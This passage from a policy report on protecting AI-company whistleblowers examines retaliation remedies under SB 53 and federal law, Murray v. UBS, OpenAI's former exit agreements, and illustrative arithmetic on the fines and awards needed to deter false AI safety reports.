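| Keeping or regaining the job | Yes, including by a court order while the case continues | Yes | Yes, if the employee wins |
| Can an arbitration agreement signed earlier keep the case out of court? | Probably | No | No |

SB 53's most useful remedy is a court order, which can require the company to keep the evaluator in her job. To get one, the evaluator only has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, which is much easier than winning the whole case. The judge must consider whether the company's treatment of her would frighten colleagues into silence, and the order stays in force even if the company appeals.

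A quick order matters most to employees whose visas depend on their employer, since damages two years later are of little use to someone who has had to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add such orders to the federal bill and to treat withdrawing visa sponsorship as retaliation.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the official fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. An employee's damages could be far larger, so the threat of a lawsuit is the main deterrent. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or $5 million for the same developer.

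Arbitration could weaken even the threat of a lawsuit. Many American employers ask new staff to agree to settle any dispute through private arbitration, which is usually confidential. Federal law leaves states little power to forbid this, and SB 53 does not prohibit it. An evaluator could therefore win her case without her colleagues or the public learning what the company did.

### Fourteen years of *Murray v. UBS*

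One Sarbanes-Oxley case has been in court for more than a decade over the meaning of "contributing factor". Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, and financial rules required him to certify that his reports expressed his own views. According to Justia's summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), he told his supervisor that two leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to make his reports support their business strategy. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted, and later recommended removing him despite having recently given him a strong review. An AI evaluator pressured to soften a system card would be in much the same position.

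UBS dismissed Murray in 2012. A jury found for him, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overturned the verdict in 2022 because the jury had not been required to find "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2024. An employee has to prove that her report contributed to her dismissal, but not that anyone at the company felt hostile towards her. A manager still retaliates if he dismisses an evaluator because her report upset an important customer, even if he likes her.

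A year after Murray's victory, the Second Circuit (2025) threw out the verdict again because of the jury instructions. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that tended to affect the decision "in any way". Judge Michael Park said that a factor must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2025). UBS no longer had to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million for Murray's legal bills.

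The two wordings sound similar, but jurors have to decide a different question under each. Under the looser one, a jury might find for an evaluator because complaints about system cards generally annoy managers. Park's version requires the jury to find that her complaint contributed to her own dismissal. That requirement is reasonable, but her manager may be the only person who knows whether it did.

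Murray, the UBS whistleblower, asked the Supreme Court to rule that a company breaks the law if it lets whistleblowing affect an employment decision in any way, while UBS suggested that, if the Court took the case, it should make it harder for employees to win (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award*, 2025). The Court refused to hear the appeal on November 24, 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). In February 2026, 14 years after UBS fired Murray, a judge ordered a full retrial (Jarvis, *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case*, 2026).

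Federal judges in New York have to follow the stricter reading. The federal appeals court that covers California has used the looser one in cases about railway workers, and California's own courts can decide what the phrase means in SB 53. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would use the same phrase, so an engineer's chances might depend on whether she worked in New York or California. Congress could avoid this by defining the phrase.

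Murray's legal bills were also almost twice his award. Few employees could pay such bills, so a lawyer who takes a case like this has to expect the employer to pay if the employee wins. SB 53 allows a judge to order the employer to pay but doesn't require it.

### A dismissal with two explanations

OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026 shows why motive is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company dismissed her within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

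The sequence of events fits both accounts. A safety executive's job includes raising objections, so almost any dismissal will follow one. But a company that wanted to remove a troublesome executive would also look for a reason unrelated to safety.

To choose between the accounts, a court would need to know when the complaint against her was made, who investigated it and whether she had opposed the people who decided to dismiss her. It would also compare her treatment with that of other executives accused of similar conduct. OpenAI holds almost all this evidence. Some of it probably concerns other employees' private affairs, and the company could not publish that part even if it supported the company's account.

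The dismissal could also have had more than one reason. If a colleague's complaint was sincere, but executives took it more seriously because they were tired of the dismissed employee's objections, then those objections contributed to her dismissal. She could pass the first stage of a retaliation claim without proving that the complaint was false. OpenAI would then have to show that it would have dismissed anyone else on the same evidence.

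However, she might not have a claim. If she only called a lawful launch unwise, and her concerns did not involve a catastrophic risk, California's whistleblower laws would let OpenAI dismiss her for saying so. No court ruling on her dismissal is publicly known.

### How often employees win

Most employees who get anything from a federal retaliation complaint get it through a settlement. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report, gives figures for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA, a Labor Department agency, investigates retaliation under more than 20 federal laws, including Sarbanes-Oxley.

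From fiscal year 2018 through 2023, 4,773 complaints to OSHA had what the agency counts as a positive outcome for the employee. OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated in 203 of them, or about 4%. The other 4,570 ended in settlements. In fiscal 2023, there were 23 such findings and 868 settlements.

These figures do not give a success rate, because GAO does not report how many complaints employees filed. They also group train drivers, accountants and nuclear workers together. A settlement could mean a large payment and a good reference, or a few weeks' wages for someone who could not afford to continue.

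The best-known study of success rates, *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 government decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 3.6% of the cases OSHA decided and 6.5% of those they took to an administrative judge. Moberly concluded that officials had read the law too narrowly and sometimes misapplied the burden of proof.

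An employee bringing a claim in 2026 might do better than those Moberly studied. Congress and the Supreme Court have since extended Sarbanes-Oxley to more workers, and *Murray* held that employees need not prove retaliatory intent. Moberly's percentages may also understate an employee's chances, because employers tend to settle the strongest claims before a ruling. But employees lost more than nine cases in ten even though Sarbanes-Oxley's burden of proof already favoured them, so a law's protections should not be judged by its wording alone.

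SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and no judgment on a retaliation claim under it is publicly known.

### The crime of retaliation

A manager who punishes a whistleblower can, in principle, go to prison. Section 1107 of Sarbanes-Oxley, now 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), made it a federal crime to deliberately harm someone, including by interfering with their job, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. The maximum sentence is ten years. Unlike the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower rules, this provision also applies outside listed companies.

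The statute covers few of the reports that an AI evaluator is likely to make. It could cover her telling an FBI agent that her company lied to the Commerce Department about a test, because she would be reporting a possible federal offence to a federal officer. It would not cover a complaint to her manager, or a report to California's attorney general that a system card violates SB 53, since that is a breach of state law reported to a state official.

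She is also less protected if she is mistaken than in a civil case, because the criminal statute covers only "truthful" information. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the manager intended to retaliate, so the rule in *Murray* does not help them. A manager who can point to missed deadlines has a fair chance of creating that doubt.

Prosecutions of employers under the statute appear to be very rare. An exact count is hard to find because section 1513 as a whole also covers people who attack or threaten witnesses. Employees have occasionally tried to use the statute in their own lawsuits. In *DeGuelle v. Camilli* (2011), a federal appeals court let a former tax employee of the manufacturer S.C. Johnson rely on it in a civil racketeering suit, though he later lost because of an earlier state court ruling.

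California also has a little-used criminal provision, Labor Code section 1103, under which an individual who violates section 1102.5 can face up to a year in jail. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar offence to the federal AI bill, with up to five years in prison for retaliating against someone who disclosed a danger to the public. They expect it to work mostly as a threat, because a company can pay damages on a manager's behalf but can't serve his sentence. That is plausible, but the threat may not deter many managers if prosecutors almost never carry it out.

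### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Court cases leave out people who suffered retaliation but didn't sue. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 people chosen at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports.

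| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Damage to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on the career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to the career | 17–30% |

The ranges reflect missing information. At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation. It was unclear whether three others did, and if all three did, the share would be 67%. The ranges don't show how far a sample of 30 might differ from whistleblowers in general.

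Half the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. This is consistent with people who started inside giving up on internal reporting.

These figures are not representative, even though the sampling was random, because the lists contain famous people. A dismissal or a death threat helps make a whistleblower famous, so the lists may exaggerate how common retaliation is. Beri and Baker also point out that the sample includes only people who reported successfully. It leaves out those whose warnings nobody acted on, who may have fared worse, and those who were too frightened to report.

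The organisations in the sample also differ from AI companies. About 43% of the cases involved government bodies, and the typical organisation had tens of thousands of employees. Beri and Baker expect whistleblowers in AI to face serious personal consequences because the industry is small and close-knit and its employees may have lucrative careers to lose. An evaluator who wins her case against one laboratory might still find that the few others with similar jobs won't consider her.

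The study is therefore good evidence that retaliation is a serious risk even for whistleblowers whose warnings succeed, but it is not good evidence that an AI employee who speaks up has a 60% chance of suffering it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can silence employees without dismissing them, through agreements they sign when they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company. LawAI explains that the ban covered even criticism that was based on publicly known facts and revealed nothing confidential. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned.

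Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Because he didn't sign, he remained free to tell people that the agreement existed, which those who signed had promised not to do.

The journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in *Vox* on May 17, 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and wrote that he had not known about it. *Vox* then published documents with Altman's signature that gave the company similar powers over employees' equity. The signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read or remembered those clauses.

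Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

On June 4, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the 13 signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

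- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and never to punish such criticism by withholding money
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let employees discuss risks openly, provided that they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against employees who go public after other methods have failed

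Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC. In a letter that *The Washington Post* reported that July, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any right to a whistleblower award. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its exit terms. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over these agreements is publicly known.

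Publicity changed OpenAI's policy before any court or regulator did. The change depended on at least one person being willing to give up a large sum of money rather than sign, and on a journalist finding out about the agreements. If everyone had signed, the agreements would probably have stayed secret for longer.

SB 53 now bans some of these terms. A frontier developer may not make a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by SB 53 or section 1102.5. Those disclosures do not include talking to journalists, so a developer could probably still pay a departing evaluator to promise never to criticise it in public, provided the agreement clearly allowed her to contact officials.

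### Why unenforceable agreements work

Courts often refuse to enforce an agreement that bars someone from reporting a crime to the government. The agreement can still silence that person, who has to decide whether to speak before a court has ruled on it. Most of the specialists GAO interviewed said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage people from reporting, even when the agreements are invalid. GAO spoke to only six organisations, most of which help or advise people on reporting wrongdoing, so this is informed opinion and does not measure how many reports are lost.

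A contract clause can keep an employee silent even if it is probably unenforceable. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in shares, and her contract has a clause cancelling them if she discloses anything confidential. A lawyer tells her there is a 95% chance that the clause is unenforceable. If she discloses, the remaining 5% is still an expected loss of $100,000, and she also has to pay the lawyer, whereas she loses nothing by staying silent.

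A company risks very little by including a clause it could never enforce. Some employees will believe the clause is binding, and if one challenges it, the company usually just can't use it against her. Unless the law penalizes companies for including such clauses, a cautious company lawyer has no reason to remove them.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, and the SEC treats a restrictive agreement as such an action. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form that threatened witnesses in internal investigations with discipline if they discussed the investigations without permission. The SEC brought the case even though it knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from contacting it.

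The rule also applies to private companies, which long included most frontier developers. In 2023, the privately owned energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. The OpenAI complaint alleged similar terms.

GAO reports that the SEC brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reporting between 2011 and November 2024, including 11 in fiscal year 2024, the most in any year. Over the same period, the SEC brought only five cases about retaliation. An investigator can prove an agreement is unlawful by reading it, without having to work out why a manager dismissed someone. The largest penalty for impeding reporting was $18 million, which J.P. Morgan's securities business paid over agreements with its clients.

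Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC. An agreement that stopped an evaluator from telling the Commerce Department about a virus experiment would violate the rule only if it also discouraged her from reporting a securities violation. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make agreements to stay silent unenforceable against someone who makes a protected disclosure, but it would not punish a company for writing such an agreement. Gitau and colleagues want to add a version of Rule 21F-17 to the bill.

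That amendment could also help the FTC's investigation of AI developers. FTC officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate with the agency or limited what they said because of their agreements. Some agreements also require people to tell the company if law enforcement contacts them, which gives the company time to prepare its answers. The FTC considers such terms unenforceable but, unlike the SEC, did not report taking action against companies for using them.

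An employee who helps the FTC also has weaker federal protection from retaliation. According to GAO, OSHA can't investigate complaints of retaliation for giving information to the FTC. A California employee could still use section 1102.5.

Settlements can place new restrictions on what employees may disclose, since a company that pays to end a retaliation case usually wants confidentiality in return. OSHA refuses to approve a settlement that limits the employee's right to give information to the government, and continues its investigation if the parties sign one anyway. This policy protects employees who complain to OSHA but not those who settle privately before complaining to anyone.

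### Shares as leverage

Employees at frontier developers have an unusual amount to lose because companies pay them largely in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures from Anthropic engineers that put median pay at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Equity normally vests over several years, and the holder may have few chances to sell it. An employee can therefore hold shares worth several years' salary, on terms her employer wrote.

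A company can take advantage of this in three ways. It can dismiss an employee before her next shares vest. It can claim a right to cancel shares that have already vested, usually called a clawback, which OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements. Or it can let her keep the shares but stop her from selling them. Shares in a private company have no public market, so employees often have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company organises and sets the rules for.

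CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million of equity each in at least two tender offers, but had limited former employees to $2 million. The company then said it would give both groups the same limit. A lower limit for former employees is not necessarily retaliation, because a company may prefer to reward people who still work there. But if a company can exclude anyone it likes, a former employee thinking of talking to a regulator has to consider whether doing so would keep her out of the next sale.

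The remedies were designed for people who live on a salary. Suppose an evaluator who earns $250,000 in cash and $250,000 in newly vested shares each year is unlawfully dismissed and spends a year out of work. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, double back pay would be $500,000 if a court counted only her salary and $1 million if it also counted the shares. If the company had also cancelled $2 million of shares she already owned, even $1 million would leave her worse off unless the court made the company return the shares or compensate her for them.

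A court would probably compensate the employee for her cancelled shares, but the rest is less certain. Gitau and colleagues think the bill's current wording likely covers both vested and unvested equity, but they warn that judges have called such losses speculative. A California appeals court also held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. Private shares are hard to value because their price may double or collapse before the case ends, and the company knows more about its prospects than the employee does.

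Gitau and colleagues propose adding equity to the bill's definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues would also state that taking back equity can be a form of retaliation. Neither change clearly covers a company that lets a whistleblower keep her shares but excludes her from every sale. To cover that case, Congress could require developers to let former employees sell on the same terms as current ones, unless the company can show a reason unrelated to a protected disclosure. The company could still cancel a tender offer for everyone, but punishing one former employee this way would also prevent current employees from selling in that offer.

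## How far each measure deters false reporting

A false safety report stays hidden only if someone at the company decides to mislead people and the employees who know the truth keep quiet. Simple arithmetic gives the size of the penalty or award needed to change either decision. Most of the evidence on whether people respond to such incentives comes from accounting fraud, healthcare and street crime, because the AI laws are too new to have produced much.

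### When a false report pays

A company that cares only about money will publish a false report if

gain > chance of sanction × total loss

The chance of sanction is the chance that the authorities discover the lie, prove it and impose a penalty.

Suppose a new model fails a test of whether it can help users make biological weapons. If the developer publishes the result, its own safety framework will require it to delay the release while engineers add safeguards, and the delay will cost $200 million. If it hides the result, it can release the model on time but faces a 10% chance of sanction. The table uses these invented numbers to compare three penalties modelled on the maximum fines in SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the EU AI Act.

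| Penalty | Total fine | Expected fine at a 10% chance of sanction | Chance of sanction needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | $100,000 | Not even 100% is enough |
| $1 million a day for 180 days | $180 million | $18 million | Not even 100% is enough |
| 3% of a $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | $120 million | About 17% |

The developer gains by lying in all three cases. Even if it were certain to pay the single $1 million fine, it would still be $199 million ahead. If the chance of sanction is 10%, a fine of that size deters only lies worth less than $100,000.

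The daily fine adds up to much more, but after 180 days it is still $20 million less than the gain. To deter a company, it would have to run for more than 200 days if the company were certain to pay, and for about five and a half years if the chance of sanction were 10%.

The fine based on turnover can deter this lie if the chance of sanction is above one in six. At a 5% chance, the expected fine is only $60 million, but at 20% it is $240 million, which makes honesty cheaper. The authorities must both detect a false report and prove their case. If a third of false reports came to light and the authorities proved half of those cases, the chance of sanction would be exactly one in six, and lying and honesty would cost the company the same.

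Delay weakens the threat further. If the company expects to pay the $1.2 billion only after five years of litigation and discounts future costs by 10% a year, the fine is equivalent to paying about $745 million today. The chance of sanction would then have to exceed 27% to deter false reporting.

A court could also make the company give up its profits from the lie, as California wants OpenAI to do. This adds little deterrence. At a 10% chance of sanction, the company still keeps its profits nine times out of ten, so the fine needed to deter the lie falls only from $2 billion to $1.8 billion.

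### What changes when an executive faces prison

The people who approve a system card may gain from a lie that is bad for the company. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) points out that managers who own little of a company may break the law to enrich themselves even when the company can expect to lose from it.

If the chance of sanction is 20%, the $1.2 billion fine costs the developer an average of $240 million, which is $40 million more than it gains by lying. An executive who owns 1% of the company bears $2.4 million of that expected fine and receives $2 million of the gain. If she also gets a $3 million bonus for releasing the model on time, she is $2.6 million better off by lying. To deter her, the fine would have to more than double, or the board would have to take back her bonus.

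If lying also carries a 5% chance of two years in prison, she will lie only when she considers the sentence no worse than losing $52 million ($2.6 million ÷ 0.05). Most executives would presumably consider it worse and so would not lie.

Because it is hard to prove what an executive knew, her real chance of prison may be closer to one in a thousand than to 5%. If it is one in a thousand, the sentence would have to seem worse to her than losing $2.6 billion to deter her.

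### What the arithmetic leaves out

Damage to a developer's reputation may deter false reporting more than any fine. Dyck and his co-authors use an earlier estimate that a company loses about 25% of its share value when a fraud comes to light. For a developer worth $100 billion, that loss would be $25 billion, and a 1% chance of it would outweigh a gain of $200 million.

However, the 25% figure comes from companies that misled investors, and some of the fall probably came from the discovery that they were less profitable than they had claimed. Customers would not necessarily cancel their subscriptions over a hidden biological weapons test. Concern for reputation can even encourage lying if an honest report of a dangerous result would frighten more customers than a lie that will probably stay hidden.

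Many people would refuse to publish a false report no matter how much it was worth. The arithmetic therefore tests whether a law would deter a company that was willing to lie, and doesn't predict how many companies are willing to.

Other people mislead the public without deciding to. A manager who badly wants to release a model may persuade himself that the test it failed was flawed. A heavier penalty won't deter him, since he doesn't think he is doing anything wrong. An auditor might deter him by asking why he examined the failed test so much more closely than the ones the model passed.

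Responsibility can also be so widely shared that nobody weighs the gain from misreporting against the penalty. One employee may shorten a test to meet a deadline, another may cut a caveat to save space, and an executive may approve the summary without reading the results. A fine on the company could still help, because it would give the board a reason to have somebody check the whole report.

### Is a bigger penalty better than a greater chance of detection?

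Nagin concludes in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. This suggests that people do not behave according to the formula, in which doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of sanction.

In several of the studies Nagin considers most convincing, longer or harsher sentences had little or no apparent effect on crime. In Florida, researchers expected offending to drop at 18, when young people begin to face adult courts, but found almost no change. In another study, young men put their chance of going to jail for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Richmond, Virginia, imposed much longer sentences for gun crimes, with no apparent effect on homicide.

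California's "three strikes" law reduced arrests by about 20% among people who faced 25 years or more for their next serious offence, compared with similar people who did not. But researchers calculated that imprisoning offenders for so long probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented would have.

A short sentence can deter people when it is nearly certain. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of a short time in jail persuaded many people to pay overdue court fines. Nagin infers that extending an already long sentence adds little deterrence. Doubling the five-year maximum for lying to a federal agency would therefore probably deter less than making such lies easier to discover.

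Tyler (2024), drawing on the wider literature, similarly ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. The National Institute of Justice, the U.S. Justice Department's research agency, summarises an earlier review by Nagin as finding that even draconian punishment is ineffective if criminals think they will probably get away with it.

Almost all of this evidence concerns street crime, which people often commit young and on impulse. A developer plans a release over months and has lawyers who read the penalty clauses, so it may respond more to the size of a fine. Even certain detection would not make a $1 million fine outweigh a $200 million gain. Legislators therefore first have to make the penalty large enough to matter compared with the gain. After that, Nagin's findings are a good reason to spend additional money on investigators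 rather than raise the fine further.

Nagin also explains that people can lose their friends, jobs and standing because of an arrest, however light the sentence. An executive whom investigators publicly accuse of hiding a test might suffer many of these losses before a court rules. Early discovery is therefore valuable as a deterrent even if the case later ends in a small settlement.

### How often fraud comes to light

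Undiscovered frauds cannot be counted directly, so Dyck and his co-authors used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to estimate their number. Andersen's clients included about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal, new auditors, journalists and investors examined Andersen's other clients much more closely.

The researchers compared how often existing frauds came to light at these companies and at companies that had used other auditors. If both groups were equally dishonest to begin with, and close scrutiny exposed three frauds for every one found under normal conditions, then normal scrutiny missed at least two-thirds of frauds. Their best estimate was that one fraud in three comes to light, with a range from 24% to 45%.

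The researchers treat this estimate as an upper limit, because close scrutiny probably missed some frauds too. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which the researchers support with earlier studies. It also relies on alleged frauds, which companies normally settled without a court deciding whether anyone intended to deceive.

False safety reports are probably detected less often than false accounts. Listed companies publish audited accounts every year, and some investors make money by finding errors in them. Few outsiders can see a frontier developer's test results, and nobody has an obvious way to profit from checking them. If only one false report in ten were detected and the authorities proved half of those cases, a $1.2 billion fine would have an expected value of $60 million, less than a third of the gain.

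### Who exposes it

In an earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), the same three economists, Dyck, Morse and Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news items per case to work out who had started the chain of events that brought it to light.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
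|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Regulators outside finance | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Employees' real share of discoveries may have been higher, because a secret tip to a journalist would count as the journalist's discovery. Employees had the great advantage of coming across evidence in their ordinary work, as AI evaluators do, while the SEC had to search for it.

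"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower provisions had any effect, so it gives little support to the idea that legal protection alone brings people forward. This is weak evidence against protection because the data covered only about two years after the law passed, but it is consistent with the retaliation that employees described. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% claimed that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

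Auditors' share of discoveries rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which the economists link to a new auditing standard that gave accountants more responsibility for finding fraud. The collapse of Arthur Andersen probably frightened auditors too. The increase is encouraging for Illinois's plan to audit AI developers, but auditors who exposed a client were also more likely to lose that client.

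### The employee's choice

Suppose the evaluator who ran the failed biological weapons test is deciding whether to tell California's attorney general that her company hid the result. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the company would retaliate, in which case she would lose $3 million in pay and shares. Without legal protection, reporting therefore costs her $1.5 million on average. These numbers are also invented.

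A law against retaliation might give a whistleblower a 40% chance of recovering $2 million, which would reduce her average loss after retaliation to $2.2 million. If the threat of a lawsuit also lowers the chance of retaliation to 30%, reporting would cost her $660,000 on average. That is less than half the expected cost without the law, but she would still be better off financially if she said nothing.

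Anonymity could be worth more to her than the right to sue. If anonymity cut the chance of retaliation to 10%, her expected loss would be $300,000 even if she could never win a case. But this assumes that the company can't work out who complained, which is optimistic when only four people ran the test.

These averages also understate her problem. A large company can survive one bad outcome, but an employee may have most of her savings in its shares. She might reasonably refuse a 30% chance of losing those savings even if someone offered her the $660,000.

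When the law doesn't give an employee enough reason to report, she has to act from conscience, and employees often do. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, at least 26 whistleblowers had a moral motive and only eight had a financial one. These cases don't show that money is unimportant, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal procedure that could have paid them.

Even whistleblowers who can expect a payment often give moral reasons for reporting. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed people who had brought lawsuits that could earn them a share of the money recovered (*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, 2010). Beri and Baker note that these whistleblowers' main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. The interviewees had an obvious reason to describe their motives favorably. Beri and Baker also note that 13 of the 26 reported stress-related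 health problems.

A moral motive to report is weaker if the employee thinks reporting will achieve nothing. At least 12 of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied doubted that anyone would act on their information. A law that funds enough staff to read and answer tips might therefore encourage reports without changing anyone's legal rights.

An employee's decision whether to report also affects the company's decision whether to lie. Suppose five people know that the system card is false, each has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one reports is 23% (1 − 0.95^5). If the authorities can prove half of the reported cases, the expected value of the $1.2 billion fine is about $136 million, and lying is still profitable.

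If better protection raised each employee's chance of reporting to 10%, the chance that someone reports would be 41% and the expected fine would be about $246 million. The company would then lose by lying, even without a larger fine or more investigators. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the same change would add less than $100,000 to the expected cost.

The company could respond by telling fewer people. If only two employees knew, each with a 10% chance of reporting, the expected fine would fall to $114 million. Secrecy around a dangerous test may be justified for security, but it also makes a false report safer for the company to publish. In practice, colleagues also don't decide independently, since each may wait for another to speak first, or one person's courage may encourage the rest.

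### Do whistleblowers change what happens next?

Whistleblowers can also strengthen a case that regulators have already opened. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) matched federal enforcement cases brought after Sarbanes-Oxley became law in 2002 with 934 complaints from employees who said their companies had punished them for reporting financial misconduct.

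Whistleblowers took part in 22.5% of the 658 cases, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. After adjusting for the seriousness of the misconduct and other differences, the researchers estimated that company penalties averaged $30.7 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without one. When someone went to prison, the average sentence was 41.9 months with a whistleblower and 22.5 months without.

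The researchers urged caution about these amounts because a few very large penalties can distort an average. Employees may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, and statistical adjustments can't completely remove that bias. The study covers only cases that regulators pursued, so it does not show how often they ignored tips. Still, an insider who can explain a spreadsheet plausibly helps prosecutors prove what an executive knew.

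Companies may also misreport less after an employee accuses them. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared accused companies with similar ones that had faced no complaint. Financial misreporting fell significantly at the accused companies, and the effect lasted for at least two years after the year of the complaint. According to Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, Wilde suggested that managers become more careful when they know the SEC may be watching.

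Part of the improvement might have happened without the complaints. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* reports that the accused companies had been more likely than others to misreport before anyone complained. Unusually bad behaviour often becomes more normal with time. The comparison group makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Wilde's result also concerns companies that had already received a complaint, so it doesn't establish that the possibility of a complaint deters other companies from misreporting.

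In their working paper *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) studied the federal workplace safety agency's press releases about companies it had penalised. They found that additional tips from employees led to more inspections, more discovered violations and fewer injuries, and concluded that the press releases had made regulators more effective.

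This result is useful for AI regulators because publicity costs little. But a missing virus test is harder to confirm than a missing machine guard, which a workplace inspector can usually see. An official who receives a tip about the test needs the records and someone who understands them.

### How whistleblower awards work

A whistleblower award could compensate an employee for losses that legal protection doesn't cover. The SEC pays people whose original information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money the government collects, as Berger and Lee explain. An employee gets nothing if the SEC drops the case or the company has no money left.

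Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In the 2009 study, whistleblowers whose suits succeeded collected an average of $46.7 million.

An employee of an AI developer could use these award programmes only in some cases. The SEC would pay only if the false report also misled investors. The False Claims Act could apply if a federal agency paid for a model because of a false statement about its testing, but a misleading system card published for the general public would not be enough. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers its own award.

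Adding awards to SB 53 would achieve little while its fines remain small. The evaluator who expects to lose $660,000 even with legal protection needs an expected award at least that large. The table uses an assumed 20% chance that her report leads to a fine the government collects.

| Fine | Award at 10% to 30% | Expected award at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 without the SEC's minimum; nothing with it | $20,000 to $60,000, or nothing |
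| $180 million | $18 million to $54 million | $3.6 million to $10.8 million |
| $1.2 billion | $120 million to $360 million | $24 million to $72 million |

A single $1 million fine would not qualify for a whistleblower award under the SEC's rules, because sanctions have to exceed that amount. The fine would have to reach $11 million to cover the evaluator's expected loss if she received 30% of it, or $33 million if she received 10%.

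A state could instead pay the whistleblower a fixed sum from a public fund. At a 20% chance of success, she would need $3.3 million. But Beri and Baker warn that an award should always be smaller than the sanction, because otherwise the company and the whistleblower could plan the violation together. If the fine were $1 million and the award $3.3 million, a developer and a cooperating insider would have $2.3 million to share. Legislators therefore have to raise the fine before they can safely offer an award that large.

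Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage of fines than the SEC does, unless the fines are large enough to make this unnecessary. Their reasons are that whistleblowers risk their careers and that AI companies can gain unusually large sums by breaking the rules. They also want fines to exceed what a company expects to gain by breaking the law, and fines capped at $1 million rarely would.

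### Do awards reduce fraud?

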